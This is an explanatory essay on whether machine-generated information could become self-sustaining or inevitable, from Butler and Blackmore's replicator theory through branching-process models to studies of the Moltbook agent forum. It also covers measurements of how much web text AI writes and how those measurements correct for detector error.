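# Will machine control of information become self-sustaining, and is that inevitable?

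## The claim, the opposing view and where they come from

Machine control of information is the extent to which computers, rather than people, collect, sort, write and distribute what a society reads, watches and keeps. Computers took over copying and storage first. Search engines then took over much of the sorting, because no staff of librarians could read and rank the whole web. In the 2020s, programs also began to write a good deal of the text. Some people expect this growth to become self-sustaining and move beyond anyone's control. Others think the companies, customers and governments involved will continue to decide what the machines do.

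Language models produce most machine-written text. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text, called its training data, to predict which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. By repeating the prediction, it can produce an essay, a translation or computer code. Much of the training data is collected by crawlers, which are programs that follow links from page to page and save a copy of each page they reach. Search engines also use crawlers to build the indexes they draw results from. An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a web browser to take a series of actions, with little or no human direction between them.

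These parts can form a loop. A model writes a page, a person or a program publishes it, a crawler saves it, and a developer trains the next model on the saved pages. Supporters of the claim argue from this loop that machine-made information will come to generate more machine-made information, that human-curated information (what a person wrote, checked or chose to pass on) will shrink to a minor input, and that nobody can prevent this. Opponents reply that the loop runs only because companies build it, customers and advertisers pay for it and governments allow it, and that any of these groups can change it.

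Machine autonomy over information is the degree to which machines collect, write, select and pass on information without a person deciding each step. A process is self-sustaining if it could continue or grow after people stopped supplying new input. A spam filter that deletes millions of messages a day without anyone seeing them has a fair amount of autonomy, but it is not self-sustaining, because it becomes less effective once people stop marking new kinds of spam.

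### Butler argues both sides

The dispute is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter headed "Darwin Among the Machines" and signed Cellarius. The writer was Samuel Butler, an Englishman who spent four years in the colony. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a historical chapter on machines and evolution, reports that he obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived.

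The letter, reprinted in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces*, treats machines as a new kingdom alongside plants and animals. In Butler's account, watches descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and usefulness to people has shaped machines as natural selection shaped living things. He argued that people are making their own successors, because every day they make machines more powerful and better able to regulate themselves, and that people will eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

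Butler raised the main objection in the same letter, which is that machines cannot breed and need people to build, feed and repair them. If mankind came to an end, he wrote, machines would fare as badly as people would without animals, "or even worse". He allowed that machines might one day acquire reproductive organs, because people had an interest in giving them some, but he thought that day very remote. He still called the outcome "simply a question of time" and urged his readers to destroy every machine at once. If anyone said this was impossible, he added, that proved the servitude had already begun. This argument makes his case very hard to test, because a society that keeps its machines by choice looks much like one that can no longer get rid of them.

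Two years later Butler argued the opposing view in "Lucubratio Ebria", which the same newspaper printed on 29 July 1865. He called it a mistake to treat machines as living things and to expect their triumph, and he attributed the mistake to "a previous correspondent", meaning himself. He now described machines as limbs that people keep outside their bodies. In his examples, a man's memory "goes in a pocket-book", and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own together.

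Butler put both positions into *Erewhon* (1872), his novel about a country that has abolished its machinery. A treatise in the novel, the "Book of the Machines", answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce by themselves. Red clover needs the bumblebee to fertilise it, yet nobody concludes that red clover has no reproductive system, and people may play the bee's role for machines. A rival author in the novel replies that a machine is just an extra limb and man a "machinate mammal". The first author wins, and the Erewhonians destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, which leads to a civil war that reputedly halves the population.

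The clover analogy shows that needing help to reproduce doesn't mean machines can't reproduce. But unlike bumblebees, people can decide to stop helping, and in the novel they do. Clover would also die out without bees, so the analogy describes a process that depends on its helper, not one that could continue alone.

### Blackmore's third replicator

The British psychologist Susan Blackmore gave the claim its modern form in a 2008 TED talk, then set out the argument in full in her 2010 essay *Temes*.

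She begins with copying. Information, unlike matter and energy, can increase, because anyone with the raw materials can make a copy. Exact copies add nothing new, but if the copies differ a little and only some survive to be copied again, new designs build up without a designer. Evolution needs only copying, variation and selection, whatever the copies are made of. The biologist Richard Dawkins had made this point in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), where he used the word replicator for any information that is copied with variations, some of which are copied more than others.

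Genes are the familiar case. Dawkins called plants and animals vehicles for their genes, copies of which survive in their offspring after they die. At some point one kind of vehicle, a sociable ape that walked upright, became good at imitation. Ways of lighting fires and making tools, and later songs and stories, passed from one individual to another and changed on the way, and people took up some versions and dropped others. Dawkins called anything that spreads by imitation a meme. Blackmore is interested in how this second process grew out of the first, as bodies that had evolved to pass on genes came to copy memes as well.

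Finally, she argues that the same thing could happen again. People built computers to store and spread memes. Like a printing press, a computer can make thousands of identical copies, but it can also alter a text and pick out the better version, which neither a press nor a book can do. Blackmore granted in 2010 that people still did most of the varying and selecting. Her exceptions were programs that recombined old texts into new essays and poems, translation programs and, above all, search engines, which assemble a new set of pages for each query by a procedure that no person carries out. In her view, once machines do the copying, varying and selecting, there is a third replicator, and humans will have been "stepping stones from one replicator to the next".

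Blackmore named the third replicator the teme, short for technological meme. Readers kept misspelling the word, and in 2014 she changed it to treme, as she relates in *Genes, memes, and temes/tremes*. Her definition had already changed. In 2008 she wanted a word for information that technology copies outside human brains, and she counted the contents of books and phones as a beginning. Her 2010 definition excludes books, because a book neither varies nor selects information. The choice of definition greatly affects any attempt to date the third replicator, which is as old as printing under the earlier definition but under the later one was barely visible when she wrote.

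Her own dates have also shifted, and none of them rests on a measurement. In 2008 she said the world was "on the verge" of having true teme machines. In her contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), a collection of short predictions by scientists and writers, she wrote that temes and their copying machinery "are here now". The 2010 essay describes the beginnings of the process, and Blackmore (2018), in *Memes and tremes from biology to the future of AI*, the summary of a talk in Melbourne, still describes the third replicator as "already emerging". She has kept returning to the subject, and her list of talks and articles in *Tremes* runs to a *New Scientist* piece of September 2023.

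### The exchange of 2010

The essay appeared on "On the Human", a US National Humanities Center website where scholars posted essays and answered comments. Three of the replies still cover most of the points on which the two sides disagree.

Alan Winfield, a roboticist, thought it too early to argue about the word "teme" because he could find no machine culture for temes to be units of. Memes are the units of human culture, which people could observe long before Dawkins named its parts. Winfield pointed out that most of the Internet is human culture in digital form, such as newspapers, gossip, music and photographs, and he regarded an idea that spreads on Facebook as an ordinary meme on a fast network. He thought the indexes that crawlers build for search engines were a better candidate for machine culture, because computers generate them for other computers to use. But Google's index and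 Facebook's have little in common, and he doubted that such different indexes amounted to anything like a culture.

Blackmore agreed with most of this. She wrote that nearly everything online was there because people had made it and other people had liked it enough to pass it on. She guessed that the part machines really copied, varied and selected was "tiny but growing", but in 2010 she had no figures to replace the guess. She asked how much storage and processing capacity such information took up, and invited any expert who knew to tell her. That was the right question, and there are now at least partial counts for the written web.

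Winfield also pressed her for a definition of a teme, and she offered two. The first is "information copied, varied and selected by machine", and the second adds that the information must be digital. Small robots in Winfield's laboratory in Bristol, which ran for about an hour and a half on their batteries, watched and imitated one another's movements, made mistakes in doing so and chose which movements to repeat. Those movements were temes only under the first definition.

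Neither definition works well for mixed cases, and most cases are mixed. Suppose a language model writes a page that no one reads before it goes online, a search engine ranks it highly and a crawler copies it into a new training set. That page is a teme under either definition. Now suppose a person asked for the page, rejected four drafts and corrected the fifth. Machines did most of the work and a person did some of the selecting. Neither definition specifies where to draw the line, so it is easier to treat autonomy as a matter of degree.

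Hans-Cees Speel, who had written on memetics, doubted that there was anything new to define. He argued that governments, religions and companies already do things that nobody foresaw or wanted, that people are born into them and cannot opt out, and that no individual understands the whole. He asked how temes differ from institutions if temes are special because they get out of control. Blackmore answered that institutions still depend on human copying and human choice, even when the results are bad. In her view, a new replicator exists only where computers vary and select information as well as copy it. She suggested that this had begun with search engines, automatically generated spam sites, some anti-spam systems, roaming bots, and worms and viruses that their makers had abandoned.

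Her answer does separate temes from institutions, but only by saying who carries out the steps. It leaves Speel's other point standing. People lost control of large social processes long before computers could write, so a process that nobody controls is no proof that machines are in charge of it. The reverse holds too, since a machine can write and select at enormous speed within limits that a company sets and can alter the same afternoon. (Blackmore's further claim, that nobody can control such a process from inside it, is a separate argument.)

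William Benzon, who studies cultural evolution, said that temes would require machines that operate substantially on their own, and he was not sure any existed. As a thought experiment, he suggested a 1980 NASA proposal for an automated factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself. Blackmore liked the example but objected that it assumed people would stay in overall control, which she doubted. She did not point to a machine that already had the independence Benzon was asking for. Another commenter was delighted by how far he could dig with a search engine. She replied that he was still the one wanting and choosing the information, and that the crucial step would come when artificial systems did similar digging "for their own purposes".

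That remark sets a stricter test than her formal definitions do. An agent that searches the web all night, discards most of what it finds and writes up the rest meets much of the formal test, but it is usually still doing a job that somebody gave it. The claim's supporters have not settled whether it requires machines with purposes of their own or only machines that do all the steps, and much of the disagreement comes from people responding to different versions of the claim.

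### Doubts about the theory itself

Other critics disputed the foundations of Blackmore's argument. When the 2008 talk went online, Neuroanthropology's *We hate memes, pass it on…* (2008) singled out one sentence: "Don't think we created the Internet, that's how it seems to us." The post's reply was, if people did not create the Internet, who did? It criticized Blackmore for turning an abstraction into a thing and then attributing desires to it.

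Half of the complaint misunderstands the word "selfish", which is a technical term here. Blackmore (2024) explains in *Gene and Meme* that a replicator spreads whenever it can, whatever the consequences for anyone else, and that this involves no wishes. The half about the Internet is sounder. People laid the cables, wrote the standards and paid for the servers, for reasons one can look up. Digital information may also have spread because of what they built, but it would still be true that people built it and had reasons to, and only that bears on whether they could have built something different.

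John Wilkins, a philosopher of biology and once an enthusiast for memes, made a deeper criticism in Evolving Thoughts' *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009). He argued that evolution does not need replicators. The idea of a replicator generalises from the gene, which is a special case because cells copy its code very accurately and rival versions compete for the same place on a chromosome. Culture has hardly anything like this. In his view, Dawkins's example of people copying a baseball cap worn backwards fails because nobody can say how many degrees count as backwards. He added that even DNA needs a cell, an environment and a process of development to have any effect. He once watched students isolate some for a project, and it sat in the test tube as white goo, slowly breaking down.

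Wilkins preferred the philosopher James Griesemer's term "reproducer", meaning a whole physical system that gives rise to others resembling it. On this account, cultural items evolve because people are their reproducers most of the time. If people dropped out, cultural evolution would in one sense continue by different means. On machines, Wilkins wrote that if people make reproducers, those will evolve too and will be novel, as every new species is, but he saw no reason to rank them as a third great stage of history.

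The complaint about sloppy copying applies less to computers than to baseball caps, because a computer file is a code that machines copy almost perfectly. Blackmore replies to such critics that a meme is whatever people copy, sharply bounded or not, and that what matters is whether the concept is useful. She admits that many researchers disagree with her about that. Wilkins's point about the test tube is harder to answer. If the unit that evolves is the whole system and not the information in it, then the question of whether machine-made information can sustain itself covers power stations, chip factories and repair crews as well as text.

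Another commenter in the 2010 exchange raised a problem with near-perfect copying. Evolution needs variation, but a program with a random error in it usually does not run, so it was unclear where useful variants would come from. Language models have largely solved this problem, because they produce new text and code on request and in any quantity. Brinkmann and colleagues (2023), who study what machines do to culture, use the ordinary theory of cultural evolution to describe generative programs as adding to the variety of cultural traits and language models as helping to transmit them. So some of the developments Blackmore was waiting for have happened, and one can accept this without accepting that there is a third replicator.

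### Counting bytes

The best-known attempt to quantify the claim is *Information in the Biosphere*, by two biologists and a communication researcher (Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp, 2016). They argue that digital technology is a new evolutionary transition, comparable with the arrival of DNA or of language. They estimate that digital storage had doubled about every two and a half years for three decades and reached 5 × 10^21 bytes in 2014, some 500 times what it would take to record the genome of every living person. The DNA in all the cells on Earth comes to about 1.3 × 10^37 bytes. If digital storage grows by 30 to 38 per cent a year, they write, it will match that total in about 110 years. Their popular version in The Conversation starts from 10^24 bytes, assumes growth of 30 to 40 per cent and gives 100 years.

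The number of years is log(target / starting amount) / log(1 + growth rate). Here the target is 10^37 and the starting amount is 10^24, so the target is 10^13 times the starting amount.

| Starting amount and target, in bytes | Growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 to 10^37 (The Conversation) | 30% | 114 |
| 10^24 to 10^37 (The Conversation) | 40% | 89 |
| 5 × 10^21 to 1.3 × 10^37 (Gillings and colleagues) | 30% | 135 |
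| 5 × 10^21 to 1.3 × 10^37 (Gillings and colleagues) | 38% | 110 |

The popular figure of 100 years is therefore in the middle of its range, while the paper's figure of 110 years holds only at its fastest growth rate. The two starting amounts differ by a factor of 200, but this shifts the date by only 16 to 20 years. The growth rate matters far more. At 20 per cent a year, growing from 10^24 to 10^37 bytes would take 164 years, and no one knows whether a trend of thirty years will hold for another hundred. Gillings and colleagues say that continued growth will need more energy or a major technological innovation.

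Even a correct date would be little evidence of autonomy. The byte counts include every copy, and copies make up nearly all of both the biological and the digital totals. Each cell of an oak carries the same genome, for example, and a popular video is stored on many disks. The counts also don't show whether people or machines chose what to copy. Most of the paper's examples of digital selection are human choices, such as retweets, YouTube views and Wikipedia edits. The only contest it describes as mostly automatic is between computer viruses and antivirus software.

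The number of bytes is also a poor measure of influence. An hour of high-definition video takes up about as much space as the text of two thousand novels, so machines could write most of the world's new prose and barely change the total amount of data. A ranking program that determines what a billion people see first may be small enough to fit on a memory stick.

As for control, Gillings and colleagues concede that digital systems cannot replicate without energy and instructions, but reply that animals cannot replicate without food either. However, a hungry animal looks for food itself, while a data centre short of electricity depends on its owners to find and pay a supplier.

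## Separating a machine majority from a self-sustaining process

Gillings and colleagues counted bytes, Winfield looked for a machine culture, and Benzon asked for machines that run on their own. They were testing different things, because the claim that machine-made information will take over contains at least five questions:

1. Do machines produce most information?
2. Do machines run the whole cycle, collecting information, selecting from it and distributing it (much like Blackmore's copying, varying and selecting)?
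3. Could the cycle go on if people stopped supplying new input?
4. Could people still stop it or redirect it?
5. Must it come about, whatever people do?

Whether machines control most information, whether that control sustains itself, and whether it is inevitable are separate questions that can have different answers. A computer worm may keep copying itself for years after its author forgets it, yet make up a tiny part of the world's data. Computers produce nearly every number in a weather forecast, but the weather service could switch them off tomorrow. Something that nobody can stop today was not necessarily inevitable, because it may have been easy to prevent ten years ago.

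### A model with one ratio

The following model is an illustration and not an estimate of anything on the real web. People add 100 new items each period. Every item lasts one period and gives rise, on average, to R machine-made items in the next, whether a person or a machine made the original. R is the reproduction ratio. If there are X items in one period, then

items in the next period = 100 + R × X

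When R is below 1, the total, X, levels off at 100/(1 − R), the solution to X = 100 + R × X. Machines made R × X of those items, so the machine share equals R. If R is 0.9, for example, machines made 900 of the 1,000 items.

If people stop adding items, the total falls to 900, then 810, then 729, halving about every 6.6 periods (log 0.5 / log 0.9). Machines make all the remaining items, but the total keeps shrinking. With R = 1.05, the total instead grows by 5 per cent a period without human input and doubles in about 14 periods.

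The machine share alone would not be enough to tell which of these two processes was under way. In the table, both start with no items, and people add 100 items in every period.

| Period | Items, R = 0.9 | Machine share | Items, R = 1.05 | Machine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 271 | 63% | 315 | 68% |
| 5 | 410 | 76% | 553 | 82% |
| 10 | 651 | 85% | 1,258 | 92% |
| 20 | 878 | 89% | 3,307 | 97% |

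Mathematicians call this a branching process with immigration, where the immigrants are the items that people add. Donald Dawson's *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) contains the standard results. If each individual leaves m offspring on average and m is below 1, the expected population approaches the average number of immigrants per generation divided by 1 − m. If m is above 1, the expected population eventually grows by a factor of m each generation. Without immigration, the population is certain to die out if m is 1 or less, unless every individual leaves exactly one offspring.

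The US Department of Energy uses the same sum to train reactor staff. In an example from its *Subcritical Multiplication Factor*, a source adds 100 neutrons per generation to a shut-down reactor. Each neutron produces 0.6 more on average, and the total settles at 250.

R is an average, so most chains can die out even when it is above 1. If the number of each item's successors follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.05, a chain that starts from a single item dies out about 91 per cent of the time. With the same mean, a process that starts from a thousand items will almost certainly survive, because only one chain has to last. A long list of machine-written pages that led to nothing is therefore weak evidence that R is below 1.

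### Why the share does not give R

Epidemiologists face the same problem when a disease keeps arriving from abroad. In *How absolute is zero?*, a paper on what it means to eliminate malaria, Cohen, Moonen and colleagues (2010) count transmission as endemic only if it "would persist even if all importation were halted". If each case causes R new cases on average, and R is below 1, each imported case leads to an average of R/(1 − R) local ones. That is one local case when R is 0.5 and nine when R is 0.9, but in both situations the disease would disappear if the imports stopped.

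Measles in Iran is a real example. In *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran*, Piri, Karami and colleagues (2019) classed 157 of 759 cases from 2014 to 2016, or 21 per cent, as infections caught abroad. Subtracting that share from 1 gave them an R of 0.79. Two other methods, based on the size of outbreaks and the number of generations they lasted, gave 0.83 and 0.76. Roughly four in five cases counted as caught within the country, yet they concluded that Iran had eliminated the disease. Their figures are approximate because 29 of the 153 outbreaks had no known source.

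Their first method cannot detect a self-sustaining process, because one minus the imported share can never exceed 1. This limitation matters more for machine-made information than for measles. Piri and colleagues assume, among other things, that indigenous transmission has stopped and that outbreaks end by themselves. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one crawlable page in four had AI-generated text in August 2026. That figure does not show that R is 0.25 for the web, because the share is still rising and the method assumes that the process is not self-sustaining, which is the point in dispute.

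The machine share can rise while the process shrinks. If R stays at 0.9 but people add 5 per cent fewer items each period, the machine share approaches 0.9/0.95, or about 95 per cent, while the total falls by 5 per cent a period. Something a little like this may be happening on Wikipedia. Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, fitted a more elaborate model to Wikipedia's growth before and after the launch of ChatGPT, and found that language models added more while people added less. A fitted model is indirect evidence, but it shows why one should check whether a rising machine share comes from more machine writing, less human writing or both.

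### R with people and R without them

R also depends on the conditions in which it is measured. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, stress that even a disease's basic reproduction number is not a biological constant, because it varies with social behaviour and the environment. Malaria researchers use one R for a population without immunity or control measures and another for the same area with those measures in place.

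The important comparison for machine-made information is between R while people read, pay and supply power, and R when they don't. Suppose each item leads to 1.05 new ones. Programs produce 0.30 of these directly from other programs' output, and the other 0.75 appear because a person read something and asked for more, or because an advertiser paid for the page. R is above 1, so the number of new items grows steadily. If the readers and advertisers left, R would drop to 0.30, and 1,000 items would lead to 300 new ones, then 90, then 27. The result depends on which human contributions are removed, since a system that could do without human writers might still need human customers, and one that needed neither would still need electricity.

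Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026 and was meant for AI agents only, offers a rough example of such measurements. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, studied its first week. Posts that attracted any comments received an average of 5.57 direct replies. Those replies received an average of 0.153 replies each, and the next layer received 0.008. Eziz interprets this heuristically as compatible with a strongly subcritical process (R well below 1), but cautions that the platform's ranking or moderation could produce the same pattern.

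These figures show that conversations among the agents ended quickly, but not that the forum needed people. Many agents ran on a timer, about every four hours, and could start new threads whether or not the old ones had ended, so the ratio of replies to comments is only one part of the forum's R.

A security breach came closer to testing the whole forum. The site closed for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, sorted accounts by how regularly they posted, since an agent on a timer posts at even intervals and one prompted by a person does not. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous and 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced. The irregular accounts came back first, and 75.4 per cent of the agents that had looked autonomous never reappeared in the period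 studied. Timing is only indirect evidence of autonomy, and some owners may have lost interest. But an agent that stays silent until its owner logs it in again depends on that owner, however regularly it posted before.

Elon Musk had called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity". Li traced the six episodes that had made the forum famous, including agents claiming to be conscious and agents founding a religion, and found that none clearly began with an autonomous agent.

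Some published values of R mean very little. *AI-Gram* (2026), a study of AI agents that post images to one another, defines a reproduction number for themes. It is the number of agents that take up a theme within 48 hours of its first appearance, multiplied by three to allow for unobserved links. A single follower gives a value of 3, and *AI-Gram* acknowledges that any theme with a follower trivially exceeds 1. The count also includes agents that arrived at the theme independently.

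### What the model leaves out

The model gives every item the same R, but spam, software and encyclopaedia articles probably reproduce at very different rates, which an average can hide. If 99 per cent of items have an R of 0.5 and the other 1 per cent each produce an average of 1.05 items of their own kind, the overall average is about 0.5, yet the small group will keep growing. Mathematicians handle such cases with a table of how many items of each type an item of any given type produces on average. The table's spectral radius, a single number computed from it, replaces R. *Moments of the stationary distribution of subcritical multitype Galton-Watson processes with immigration* (2020) notes that without immigration the population dies out exponentially fast when this number is below 1.

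Quality and attention are missing too, so a page that nobody opens counts for as much as one that a million people rely on. Nettasinghe and Zhao include quality, the skill of the models, the skill of people, the number of questions people ask the models, and a gate that represents the editors and moderators who decide how much machine output to admit. In their equations, machine additions are proportional to people's questions, so they stop if nobody asks anything. Less skilled people ask more, so machine-made text could grow as human knowledge declined and still depend entirely on human demand. This follows from the model's assumptions and isn't a finding about the world, but it describes a plausible way to get a machine majority that isn't independent of people.

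Finally, no process can keep doubling every 14 periods indefinitely. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) uses a branching process to describe how one claim leads to others in groups of cooperating AI agents. When each claim leads to more than one new claim, activity grows rapidly until it is limited by the number of agents, the amount of text they can take in and their capacity to communicate. Power, computing and money would limit growth on the web in a similar way. As a process approaches such a limit, its R falls towards 1 and the total levels off. A flat total could therefore come from either a self-sustaining process that has reached its limit or a dependent one that people keep adding to.

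### Control and inevitability

A self-sustaining process may still be under control. In DOE's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)*, a reactor is "critical" when its chain reaction is self-sustaining and the number of neutrons is steady. This is ordinary operation, and operators adjust the reactor to reach it on purpose, as the textbook chapter *Neutron multiplication factor* explains. A process can also be out of control without being self-sustaining. With R at 0.9, it would fade if everyone stopped contributing to it, but millions of people may each have a reason to continue and no way to agree on stopping.

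Evidence about control has to come from attempts to exercise it, such as those on Moltbook. Li found that four accounts had written 32 per cent of all comments there, and that their share of activity fell to 0.5 per cent after the platform intervened. *Form Without Function* (2026), a later study of the same forum, found that the agents changed their behaviour overnight when the platform set hard limits but largely ignored softer guidance. Unlike the web as a whole, however, Moltbook had one operator who could change the rules for everybody.

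Inevitability is a much stronger claim than loss of control. An R above 1 describes a process under present conditions. An outcome is inevitable only if it would occur under every set of conditions that people could realistically bring about, so one feasible course of action that avoids it is enough to refute the claim.

| Question | Observation that would answer it | Commonest wrong inference |
|---|---|---|
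| Do machines produce most information? | A count of new items of a stated kind, in a stated period, sorted by who made them | Machines make most of it, so it would continue without people |
| Do they run the whole cycle? | Records that follow items from collection to reader and show each point where a person decided | A machine account posted it, so no person was behind it |
| Could the cycle go on without human input? | R over several generations after people have withdrawn, with a list of what they withdrew | It is growing now, so R would stay above 1 without people |
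| Could people stop or redirect it? | A serious attempt to do so, followed long enough to see whether the activity returns or moves elsewhere | Nobody has stopped it, so nobody can |
| Must it come about? | A demonstration that every feasible course leads there, or one feasible course that does not | The trend has been steady, so it will continue |

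## Measuring how much text machines write

Whether machines produce most information is the easiest of the five questions to answer with a number, at least for text on the web. Even so, studies from 2025 and 2026 give figures from 9 to 74 per cent. Most of them counted different things, so they contradict one another less than that range suggests.

To measure prevalence, the share of a set of texts that AI wrote or edited, researchers first choose the set. They then draw a sample from it, run a detector on the sample (a program that estimates from the wording whether a language model wrote a text) and correct for the detector's mistakes.

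### Choosing what to count

The set can be a stock, meaning everything online on a given date, or a flow, meaning what people and programs added in a given period. A count of the stock includes the many pages that are older than ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, by Adam Visokay and colleagues, measures the stock of text on the web. The researchers used 71 snapshots, from January 2019 to August 2026, from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that saves a copy of part of the public web roughly once a month. From each snapshot they drew about 20,000 domains (sites' registered names), then random pages within each domain. They included all of the roughly 900 most central domains, because a simple random sample would have contained very few of them. The final sample had 5.1 million pages, with no restriction on language, each containing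 at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) also used Common Crawl for the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimated how much new web text is AI-generated. They sampled pages from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025 and took the oldest saved copy of each page. They dropped pages that were not in English or had no paragraph of at least 100 words, then ran their detector on only the longest paragraph of each remaining page. They call these pages newly published websites, although a page may have been online for a while before the Archive first saved it.

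The other large count of new material is *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026 by Graphite, a search-marketing firm. Graphite selected 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, published between January 2020 and March 2026. Each had to have a label in its code identifying it to search engines as an article. Sites that want search traffic have the most reason to add this label, so the sample probably leans towards commercial publishing.

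| Study | What it counted | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | All pages with enough text, any language | August 2026 | 23.6% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | The same, English only | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
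| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages | First half of 2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | First quarter of 2026 | 49.9% |

The studies also differ on how much AI involvement a page needs to be counted. Graphite counts an article only if AI produced most of it, while the other three also count pages that a person wrote and a model edited. The highest figure in circulation seems to come from the loosest test. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites dominated by machine-generated text, cites a 2025 survey of 900,000 new pages by Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software. According to the survey's title, 74 per cent of those pages "include" AI content. Such a test could count a long page that has only one AI-written passage.

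None of these counts covers the whole Internet. Crawlers can't reach pages behind logins or inside apps, and detectors are unreliable on very short texts, so most social media posts, comments and reviews are missing.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. It flags some human writing as AI-written, and the share of human texts it flags is its false-positive rate. It also misses some AI writing, and the share of AI texts it does catch is its sensitivity. If p is the true share of AI texts, then

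flagged share = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose Open Pangram, a free detector from the company Pangram, flags 200 of 1,000 English pages. Visokay and colleagues found that it had a false-positive rate of 4.5 per cent on English web pages from before 2022. It caught 72 per cent of the fully AI-written English texts in RAID, a public test collection. With these rates, the AI-written share is p = (0.20 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045) = 0.155 / 0.675, or about 23 per cent, which is about 230 pages. The detector caught 165 of them and missed 65, and it wrongly flagged 35 of the 770 human ones.

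The result depends heavily on the two error rates. If the sensitivity were 95 per cent, the same 200 flags would mean that AI wrote 17 per cent of the pages. If the sensitivity stayed at 72 per cent but the false-positive rate were 1 per cent, the estimate would be 27 per cent.

These rates vary with the kind of text, so they can't be measured once and reused. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of the human-written texts in a test collection. At that threshold, it flagged 4.5 per cent of real English pages and 28.5 per cent of pages that mixed English with another language. All of these pages dated from before 2022, when ChatGPT did not yet exist, so an uncorrected count would have wrongly attributed more than a quarter of the mixed-language pages to AI. The false alarms clustered within particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered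 the detector.

Old pages are a good test of false positives because people wrote nearly all of them. Visokay and colleagues assumed that 30 snapshots from before 2022 were human-written and checked this with Pangram's paid detector, Pangram 4. It flagged 2 of 20,100 old pages, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

Sensitivity is harder to measure, since nobody has a large collection of web pages known to be AI-written. Researchers have to use test collections instead, and in these Open Pangram detected from 66 to 100 per cent of the English texts with AI involvement. For other languages it detected only 36 per cent, in a collection built with models from around 2023. At that rate, and with almost no false positives, there would be nearly three AI-written pages for every page flagged. The estimates for non-English pages are therefore much less certain.

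Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of the formula. Their statistical model combines two detectors, allows different error rates for different kinds of page, and carries the uncertainty in those rates through to the result.

Other studies did less to correct for detector errors. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, set their detectors to flag 1 per cent of older articles and found that they flagged over 5 per cent of new English ones. They presented this as a lower bound, but if the detectors caught all AI text, the formula would reduce 5 per cent to about 4. False positives distort such estimates most where AI text is rare.

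Dolezal and colleagues did not correct for detector errors because, in their tests, their version of Pangram made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words. But their test of text length used only 20 AI texts and 20 human texts in each length band, and a detector that misses one AI text in eight would still catch all 20 about 7 per cent of the time.

Graphite tested its three detectors on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT and on 6,000 that it generated with current models. All the false-positive rates and average miss rates were below 2 per cent. Correcting for these errors moves its latest figure only from 49.9 to 49.6 per cent. But Graphite didn't test AI drafts that a person had rewritten, which may be harder to detect.

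Even a detector that works well for counting can be wrong about a particular text. In the example above, 35 of the 200 flagged pages were human-written. On a site where AI wrote only 20 of 1,000 pages, the same detector would flag about 14 of those and 44 human ones, so most of its flags would be wrong. This matters when people act on a flag for a single text. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after awarding the prize, because a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the story. The author denies using AI.

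### One page in four

After correction, Visokay and colleagues estimate that 23.6 per cent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95 per cent interval of 22.9 to 24.4. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026.

The rise was uneven across domains. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, a score based on how many other domains link to each one and how well linked those domains are. In the most central group, which includes Wix, Yahoo, Harvard and the European Union, 11.6 per cent of pages had AI text. In the least central group, made up of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, 27.5 per cent did. The two least central of the six groups held about 70 per cent of the pages and accounted for 79 per cent of the increase since December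 2021.

The share also varied by type of address and language. It was 29.5 per cent for .com addresses and about 6 per cent for .edu and .gov. For pages with no English it was 17 per cent, roughly half the figure for English-only pages. These gaps remained when the researchers compared groups with the same mix of page lengths, languages and other features.

The narrow interval around 23.6 per cent understates the uncertainty. Researchers cannot assume that any page from after 2022 is human-written, so a rise in flagged pages could mean more AI text or a detector that has become worse at recognising human text. Visokay and colleagues assume that the detector's error rates changed once, after the last of the old snapshots, and then stayed the same. The estimate stays between 22.3 and 24.2 per cent under various versions of that assumption. Assuming no change gives 27.7 per cent but fits the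 data much worse. When they let the false-positive rate drift from one snapshot to the next in a small trial, the final estimate ranged from 9 to 22 per cent. They point out that with a model this flexible, a real increase can be mistaken for detector error.

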